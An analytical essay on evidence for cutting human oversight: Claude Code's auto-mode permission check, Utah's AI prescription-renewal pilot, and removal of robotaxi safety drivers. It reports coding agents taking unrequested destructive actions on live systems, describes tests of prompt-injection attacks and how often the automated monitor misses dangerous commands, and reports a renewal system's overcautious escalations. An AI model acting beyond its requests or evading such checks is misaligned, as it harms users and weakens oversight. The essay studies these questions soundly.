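When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it argued that the check only had to be as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, which is a lower standard than careful review. In March it had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approved every action carefully, so its case now depended on showing that few people were that careful.

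Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in March. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern safe actions. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and somebody who never read anything would approve 100%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of its requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work, which is better evidence that they treat approval prompts differently. However, a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

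Users' settings are stronger evidence that the prompts were failing. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Auto mode added a review to those sessions, which previously had none.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the 61% figure may not hold for developers in general.

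*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give even an attentive user enough information to judge the action, for instance because it named a script but not what the script would do. Fatigue is therefore only part of the problem.

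### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's evidence included an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work with Claude Code. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command caused no harm. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands. The testers rejected 13.6% of them, while auto mode blocked 89%.

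The published counts also show how far the two reviewers overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People were a poor backup for the check in this experiment because they rejected just 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

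The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Anthropic presents this decline as evidence of fatigue, and it is consistent with that explanation. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, so fatigue does not explain most of the failures.

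One likely reason is that the testers worked in an environment the researchers had set up for the study, with none of their own files or customers at risk. A developer who sees a command to delete a folder of their own work has a much stronger reason to stop, and knows what is in the folder. Paid testers may also have wanted to finish quickly, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands easily, but the rate for developers on their own projects may be far from 13.6%.

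The result for auto mode has a different weakness, because the vendor swapped in commands that were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the agent's own attempt to solve the task. Overeager actions are harder to judge because they look like reasonable steps towards what the user wanted. If the vendor also reused a small number of commands, the results of the 1,053 trials depend more on which commands the testers chose than on how well the check works in general.

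People did far better in an experiment with a different design. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and other everyday tasks. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven. An automated reviewer stopped about 54%, and the difference could be due to chance. A third group, who wrote standing rules in advance, stopped only about 40%, mostly because they chose to have the agent ask them and then approved the actions.

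Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They read descriptions in plain language and had practised on examples. Bad actions were also common, at seven in 18, whereas each tester saw one planted command among what could be dozens of prompts. The study shows that a person's catch rate depends heavily on how many prompts there are, how clear they are and how often something is wrong. It does not show that auto mode is worse than Anthropic found, because the automated reviewer in the study was a different system. Anthropic compared its check with people using one kind of prompt, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

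### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each harmful action from 0 to 10 for severity and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. An action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

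This comparison concerns actual damage, so it is more relevant than the tester study, but it includes only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 in auto mode, and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual sessions and 3% of the auto mode ones. There would be 63 seriously harmful manual sessions (6.3% of 1,000) and 72 in auto mode (2.4% of 3,000). Auto mode would have the higher rate of harm overall, despite the lower rate among flagged sessions. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the share of sessions flagged in each mode nor the number of sessions examined, so readers can't rule this out or calculate a margin of error.

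Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic was advising them at the time not to substitute auto mode for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed this advice would have used manual approval for work on live systems, where an error is most likely to score 7 or more. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because auto mode lets an agent work for longer, which gives it more chances to go wrong.

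Random assignment would have dealt with most of these problems. Anthropic could have changed the default for a random half of the eligible accounts a month before the rest, then compared serious harm across all sessions in the two groups. People could still have changed modes, but the groups would have been similar at the start. The company would also have needed a way to detect harm equally well in either mode, such as auditing random sessions from both groups.

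Every figure in this comparison comes from Anthropic, whose model also did the grading. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since it says that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The data are still worth considering, and few other companies have published as much, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic chose or graded the sessions.

### Tests by outside companies

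Anthropic paid for two outside tests of attacks on the agent. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check after studying some of them, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

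Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If repeated runs of a scenario are very similar, the sample is effectively closer to 72 than to 720, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the attack success rate. It is also hard to tell from this test how much auto mode contributed, because even with permission checks switched off, Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all attacks, and only 0.09% succeeded.

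Responding to the August announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He would prefer to limit the data and tools that an agent can reach, so that a missed attack does less damage. Developers expressed similar wishes when Wu and colleagues surveyed them on what would make them grant an agent more autonomy. More than half of their answers called for limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them.

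### High-stakes work and the extension to other apps

Anthropic still recommends human review for some work, even with auto mode available. Its August announcement advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's current Claude Code manual, lists manual approval as best for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. According to the same manual, terminal sessions in recent versions start in auto mode by default on every plan.

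Anthropic gives this advice even though its own study found that people approve 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if an engineer who reads a few important commands closely does much better than a tester with little at stake, but none of Anthropic's published studies measured that kind of review. The advice also relies on users to recognise high-stakes work in advance and change the setting, even though an agent with a routine task can reach a live database unexpectedly.

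The October change took auto mode further beyond what the evidence covers. Anthropic notes that the August data are specific to Claude Code, while many users of the other apps are not developers and want help with tasks like email and documents. The check may work well in those apps, and Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products. But an error rate measured on coding commands does not carry over to a different mix of actions, and some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone by restoring a backup.

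Auto mode also leaves fewer labeled examples of its own mistakes. Some of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's first evaluation came from employees refusing a prompt, but Anthropic's staff now use auto mode by default, so they see fewer prompts. Random audits of the actions that the check allows could replace those labels.

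## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

In October 2025, Utah allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to have an AI system renew prescriptions in a 12-month pilot. Doctronic needed the state's permission because normally only licensed clinicians may renew prescriptions, whereas Anthropic could decide for itself when to drop Claude Code's approval prompts. In the pilot, physicians check less of the system's work as its record grows. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot began in December and patients paid $4 per renewal.

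### The agreement

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its signed contract with Doctronic as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract allows Doctronic's system to authorise 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of 192 medicines, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers and blood thinners. The system can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug restricted by law because people may abuse it). The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

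A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system compares the prescription with Surescripts' records of dispensed medicines. It then asks the patient whether the medicine is working, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It recommends renewal if the answers fit its guidelines, and otherwise escalates the case to a physician. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes its reporter's attempt to renew a normally eligible prescription. The system refused and offered a video call with a doctor. The refusal may have been correct, because the reporter had refilled the prescription recently.

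The contract reduces physicians' review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Utah has since changed the threshold for leaving phase 1. The contract set a single threshold of 250 patients across all 192 medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

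By phase 3, most renewals would reach the patient without a physician having seen them. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious mistake in 1% of them, the 50 to 100 renewals that physicians reviewed would include, on average, at most one of the ten mistakes. Physicians would still decide escalated cases, pharmacists could refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, and a second language model would read every conversation.

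The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum for any of these measures. The 250 figure therefore specifies only the number of cases, and the state's office has to judge whether the system did well enough in them.

### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged the other 31% overly cautious.

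The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases. If the 91% came from 100 renewals, its 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 95%.

For every 100 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
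|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| System escalated the case | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The state emphasised the nine unnecessary escalations and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. But the table also shows that physicians thought about 25 of the 100 requests needed more than an automatic renewal, and the system recommended renewing six of those. If the physicians were right, the system's false negative rate was about a quarter.

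Doctronic sent the disputed renewals to a second physician, who in most cases thought the first had been wrong to ask for more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. By that measure, the system wrongly recommended renewal in about two of every 100 requests, and its false negative rate was about 10%.

This procedure could only raise the score, because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. If a second physician had also read the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 83% of the system's recommendations. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, claims that reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other. The published figures can't support this claim for the same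 reason. To test it, two physicians would have to review the same random sample of cases independently.

The disagreements may not have been dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement, and none was higher than "minor-to-moderate", but these were the company's own ratings and covered only its first two monthly reports.

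Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious escalations. That would help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily, but the system could also approve more renewals that should have gone to a physician. The state's office wrote that it wasn't rushing to reduce overcaution, and that it drafts its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. Doctronic may still gain something, because in January it was offering a free video consultation, normally $39, to patients whose renewals the system refused.

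### The 99.2% agreement cited before launch

Before the pilot, Doctronic told Utah that its system's treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. The figure from the pilot was 91%, but the two figures measure different tasks, so the difference does not mean that the system got worse.

The 500 cases were urgent-care video visits for new complaints that needed diagnosis and treatment. Researchers, including both of Doctronic's founders, compared the system's conclusions with the clinicians'. The main diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases, so the treatment plans often matched even when the diagnoses did not. This is plausible for urgent care, where clinicians may give the same advice for different minor infections.

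Renewing a prescription means deciding whether a medicine chosen months or years ago is still right for the patient. The answer may depend on a recent blood test or hospital stay. An urgent-care study includes few of these decisions, so it provides little evidence about how well the system makes them.

The comparison also worked differently in the two studies. In Utah, a physician reads the system's recommendation and can ask for more information before accepting it. In the earlier study, as Doctronic described it to the state, researchers compared the system's plan with the clinician's. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* describes the result as clinicians agreeing with the system's plans, which makes the earlier study sound more like Utah's review than it was. Neither study measured what happened to the patients.

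### What 250 renewals can show

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error are compatible with a true serious-error rate of up to about 1.2%. If the next 1,000 renewals also had no serious errors, the upper bound for all 1,250 would fall to about 0.24%. But in those 1,000 cases, patients would receive their medicine before a physician checked the decision.

Switching to a separate threshold for each group of medicines makes the gate much stricter overall. The contract's drug list has nine classes, and if the state uses these as its groups, the system needs 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before every medicine can leave phase 1. But the upper bound on the error rate for each class is still 1.2%, and a class can contain very different drugs. The cardiovascular class has about 40, from common cholesterol pills to strong diuretics, which make the body shed water and salt. If one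 drug accounts for 5% of the renewals in its class, physicians will see it about 12 times in 250, and 12 renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 22%.

The state also now counts prescriptions instead of patients, as the contract did. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If a patient renews three blood pressure drugs and doesn't mention a new kidney problem, all three decisions may be wrong for the same reason. So 250 prescriptions from 100 patients could provide little more evidence than 100 prescriptions from different people.

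The reviewing physicians may also miss some serious errors, because they see the system's recommendation and judge each renewal from the information it collected.

### Harms that appear later

Some harms from a wrong renewal take months to develop, so a physician who reviews the case the same day can't observe them. Suppose 2% of patients on a diuretic develop a dangerous salt imbalance within six months, and only a blood test would reveal it early. Five of the first 250 patients would be affected. If none of the five had symptoms when they renewed, physicians could approve all 250 renewals and the record would show no errors.

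According to the Utah office's May memorandum, Surescripts data show which medicines a patient collected, but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or notes from recent visits. The data can miss a decline in kidney function, which matters for metformin, a common diabetes drug, or a psychiatrist's diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. They can also miss a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a medicine that still looks active in the pharmacy records. The system asks patients about their health, but they may forget such changes or not know about them.

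The American College of Physicians wrote to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board that a renewal request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is worsening. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also wrote to the state, raising concerns about overdue lab work and new side effects.

In the memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record or give the patient a free video visit with a clinician. It recommended a weaker rule that the company encourage patients to accept one of these and record why any declined. The office argued that a strict rule could exclude people without a regular doctor, who made up 22% of Utah adults in one survey, and that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most.

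This last argument fits poorly with the rest of the memorandum, which proposes new safeguards for several medicines on the list. For two blood thinners and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system would ask about signs of bleeding before every renewal and escalate if the patient reported any. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit after about 90 days and a physician's review every six months after that. People on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at 60 days and then every three months, because the drug can affect blood sugar, bones and the adrenal glands. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at 90 days.

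Scheduled tests and visits protect against delayed harm better than reviewing more renewals does, because they check for the harm when it is likely to appear. The contract requires only that patients see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The state's slides list better health-record requirements and clearer procedures for certain drugs among the changes to the pilot, but give no details.

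Delayed harms may also be missing from Doctronic's reports. The company must tell the state about any bad health outcome it learns of, but a patient who starts bleeding will probably go to a hospital, and the hospital may not know who renewed the prescription. The state could look for these cases by following patients' hospital and laboratory records for a year and comparing them with those of similar patients whose own clinics renewed their medicines. At launch, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) promised to track safety outcomes and whether patients kept taking their medicine, but the contract doesn't require a comparison group.

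A comparison with current practice might favour the AI system. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to not taking medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting them. Ordinary renewals are also often quick. According to the office, clinicians may approve them from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. But the office concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor at least sees the patient in person.

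### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also objected on medical grounds that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. The board warned that without this review, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

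The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called such agreements a "controlled test" and said that medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch. It argued that the pilot already met the standard of care, because a physician reviewed every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel it at any time. This was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's main objection, because the pilot is meant to find out whether the physician review can stop.

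Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, took a position between the two in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She argued that the pilot deserved serious analysis because many patients struggle to reach a prescriber and renewals add unpaid work for clinicians. But she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a prescribing error injured someone. The state's slides list her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

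Her concern about liability was justified. The contract preserved patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state's office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure against it. Doctronic had said at launch that it carried malpractice insurance for the system.

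Every renewal also names a licensed physician, which the state presents as a way to keep a person accountable. But in the contract, the licensing division agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that relied on the system, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient could still sue, but the physician would have less reason to worry about losing a licence.

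Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a vendor makes large changes to an approved system without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic needs written permission to go beyond the approved plan, and can't add medicines on its own. But the plan provides for continual updates, and the contract doesn't require the count of reviewed cases to restart after an update. If, after 200 reviewed renewals, Doctronic tuned the system to escalate less, the new version could reach the threshold after physicians had reviewed only 50 of its renewals.

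Doctronic's founders say they began with a very conservative drug list and point out that the system checks for drug interactions at every renewal. Oskowitz told Politico that the system performed more checks than a typical physician visit and was "infinitely safer than a human doctor." The published results can't support the safety comparison because they measure the system's agreement with physicians and include no error rate for physicians working alone.

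### Status in late 2026 and similar pilots

As of late November 2026, Utah does not appear to have announced that any group of medicines has left phase 1. The pilot's original term ended in October, and extending it required a new decision by the state. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in early November that the state had kept the programme but dropped flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

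The state has also started an independent evaluation, but no results seem to be public. According to its slides, the evaluation includes outside validation of the reported data. That could confirm the 91% agreement rate, but testing whether the recommendations were right would require a blind audit by outside physicians with the full health records.

Utah has approved more pilots. Legion Health and August AI also have agreements to renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will use AI to plan pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October, goes furthest beyond Doctronic's. Its app scores a patient's acne from photographs and can issue a first prescription for one of eight creams or gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Nolla met with the licensing board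 before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

Nolla's agreement also sets a minimum standard, which Doctronic's lacks. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), physicians must agree with at least 95% of Nolla's prescriptions, and the app must never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug and needs a physician at once. Doctronic's first results would fail the 95% standard if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%), but pass if either physician's approval were enough (97%). A minimum percentage therefore also needs a rule for settling disagreements between physicians.

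The hard-stop condition is strict, but 100 patients may provide little evidence that the app meets it, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. If there are ten such patients and the app catches them all, it could still miss up to about 26% of similar patients in future.

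## Crash records and the removal of safety drivers from robotaxis

Companies that run robotaxis, or driverless taxis, started with an employee behind the wheel who could take over, and later removed that employee. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides when a company may remove the safety driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the longest driverless record in the United States. Crashes are also harder to overlook than wrong prescription renewals, so robotaxis should be one of the better tests of whether a good record can justify less supervision.

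### California's three permits

Rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 require a company to test with a driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial driverless service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The table gives the requirements for ordinary cars.

| Stage | Test miles needed to move on | Regular reports to the DMV |
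|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 50,000 | Monthly: miles, takeovers after system failures. Also hard braking |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 | Monthly: miles, immobilised cars. Also hard braking |
| Commercial driverless service | | Quarterly: miles, immobilised cars |

An immobilised car is one that has stopped in traffic and needs help to move. At every stage, companies must also send the DMV the crash reports they file with the federal government.

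The company has to submit a safety case, which the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV approves a commercial service under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* if the application is complete and the evidence satisfies the department that the system meets this standard. The rules don't set a maximum crash rate.

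The 50,000-mile requirement is a weak test of safety. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one every 480,000 miles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash are compatible with a rate of up to 60 per million, nearly 30 times the human rate. A car that crashed ten times as often as people do would still have about a 35% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says that the department based the requirement on testing by companies it had already approved, and that it won't rely on mileage alone. The decision therefore depends mostly on how well the department can judge the safety case.

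A company with a commercial permit must have it amended before adding a type of road, a new area or a different vehicle model, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. To qualify for the amendment, it must first drive another 25,000 test miles. The list of changes that need an amendment does not include new versions of the driving software, although an update can make the record from earlier versions less relevant.

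Companies need separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for an expansion that the DMV had approved on 21 November 2025. The CPUC (2026) answered on 14 August, nearly nine months after the DMV's approval.

### Disengagement counts

Under the previous rules, companies testing in California reported every year how often their cars' automated driving was switched off, an event the state called a disengagement. According to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, the reports had to explain what caused each disengagement and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. Journalists and investors ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement.

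The ranking was unreliable because companies decided for themselves which takeovers counted. The old rule covered failures of the technology and cases where safe operation required the driver to take over. If a driver grabbed the wheel because a cyclist wobbled, one company might report the takeover, while another might run a simulation, conclude that the car would have driven safely without the driver, and leave it out.

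Routes also differed. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, one on wide suburban roads with 10 disengagements and the other in central San Francisco with 50. The second company's ratio is five times worse, even though its software may be better. A company could also improve its ratio by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, though waiting longer would make testing more dangerous.

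The companies also complained that the numbers in these reports gave little insight into their technology, according to FenderBender's *Testing Summaries Better Than Disengagement Reports* (2020). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' association, questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety. Both had an interest in reporting less, but they were right about this measure. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, objected that the explanations for disengagements were vague. Waymo had often given "perception discrepancy" as a cause, and explained that this meant a sensor system had failed to detect an object correctly only after the DMV asked for more detail.

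The new rules count only takeovers that follow a system failure, and companies must report them even if a simulation suggests nothing would have happened. Someone still has to judge whether the system failed, and the routes still differ. The hard-braking measure is more precise. It covers braking by the automated system that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. But cautious software may brake hard to avoid a child, so more hard braking doesn't always mean worse driving.

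A company also loses takeover counts when it removes the safety driver, because nobody is at the wheel to take over. That is when it most needs another measure, and the main evidence from then on is crashes.

### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

Waymo researchers have compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in a series of papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, both led by Kusano. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. The second, published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types.

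To build a human benchmark that matched Waymo's driving, the researchers used human crashes and mileage from the places where Waymo operated, restricted to similar vehicles and types of road. They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If human drivers have 100 two-car collisions in 100 million miles, 200 vehicles have crashed, so the rate is 200 crashed vehicles per 100 million miles. A Waymo that collides with another car counts as one crashed vehicle, so comparing Waymo's rate with the 100 collisions would make human drivers look twice as safe as they are.

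Waymo also has to report even small bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the 7.1-million-mile study corrected for this underreporting. The correction is reasonable, but it is an estimate, and a larger correction makes Waymo look better. It matters less for serious crashes, which rarely go unreported.

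The largest reduction in the 56.7-million-mile study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). The reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and single vehicles were also statistically significant. The study found no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse, though for rare types there may have been too little data to detect a difference.

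Insurance claims give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study of 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers from the same postal areas. Compared with newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Third parties file these claims when they think the Waymo was at fault, so the figures don't depend on Waymo's descriptions of its crashes.

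Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, and it announced its 200 millionth in February 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company was offering driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but its crash rate per mile fell.

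### Injuries and deaths

Waymo's mileage is more than enough to support claims about injuries. At the national rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would injure about 150 people in 200 million miles. If Waymo's rate were 80% lower, there would be about 30 injuries over the same distance, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Deaths are much rarer. The human rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, so human drivers would cause two or three deaths in 200 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles if there are no deaths, about 435 million if there is one, and about 580 million if there are two.

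Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the human benchmark also includes vehicles whose drivers weren't at fault, so a fair comparison has to count this crash. The national death rate also includes rural highways, where Waymo's taxis don't drive, so a benchmark for city streets alone would have to be calculated separately. The data suggest, but don't yet directly establish, that Waymo causes fewer deaths, since crashes that injure people badly are the most likely to kill.

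### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October.

After the Atlanta incident, the school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed footage from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. By early December it had found 20 cases since August in which a Waymo illegally passed a bus. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025) reports that in one case a student was still crossing the road.

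None of these incidents appears in a crash comparison, because nobody was hit. The bus cameras, installed to catch human drivers, gave the district a way to check on Waymo that most places don't have. In a city without them, the same failures could easily have gone unnoticed.

Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November that it had updated its software. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's reply that five violations had occurred since that letter. Waymo updated the software again in mid-November and said that its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. The district asked it to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused but agreed to a recall, which for a software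 fault means a registered update rather than a return to the garage. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

Education Week (2026) reported that Austin had documented 23 violations by 23 January, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry. Three of them occurred in the four or five school weeks after the recall, compared with 20 in about 15 weeks before it. At the old rate, there would have been about six after the recall, and there would be three or fewer by chance about 15% of the time. The update may have helped, but the Austin counts are too small to confirm it.

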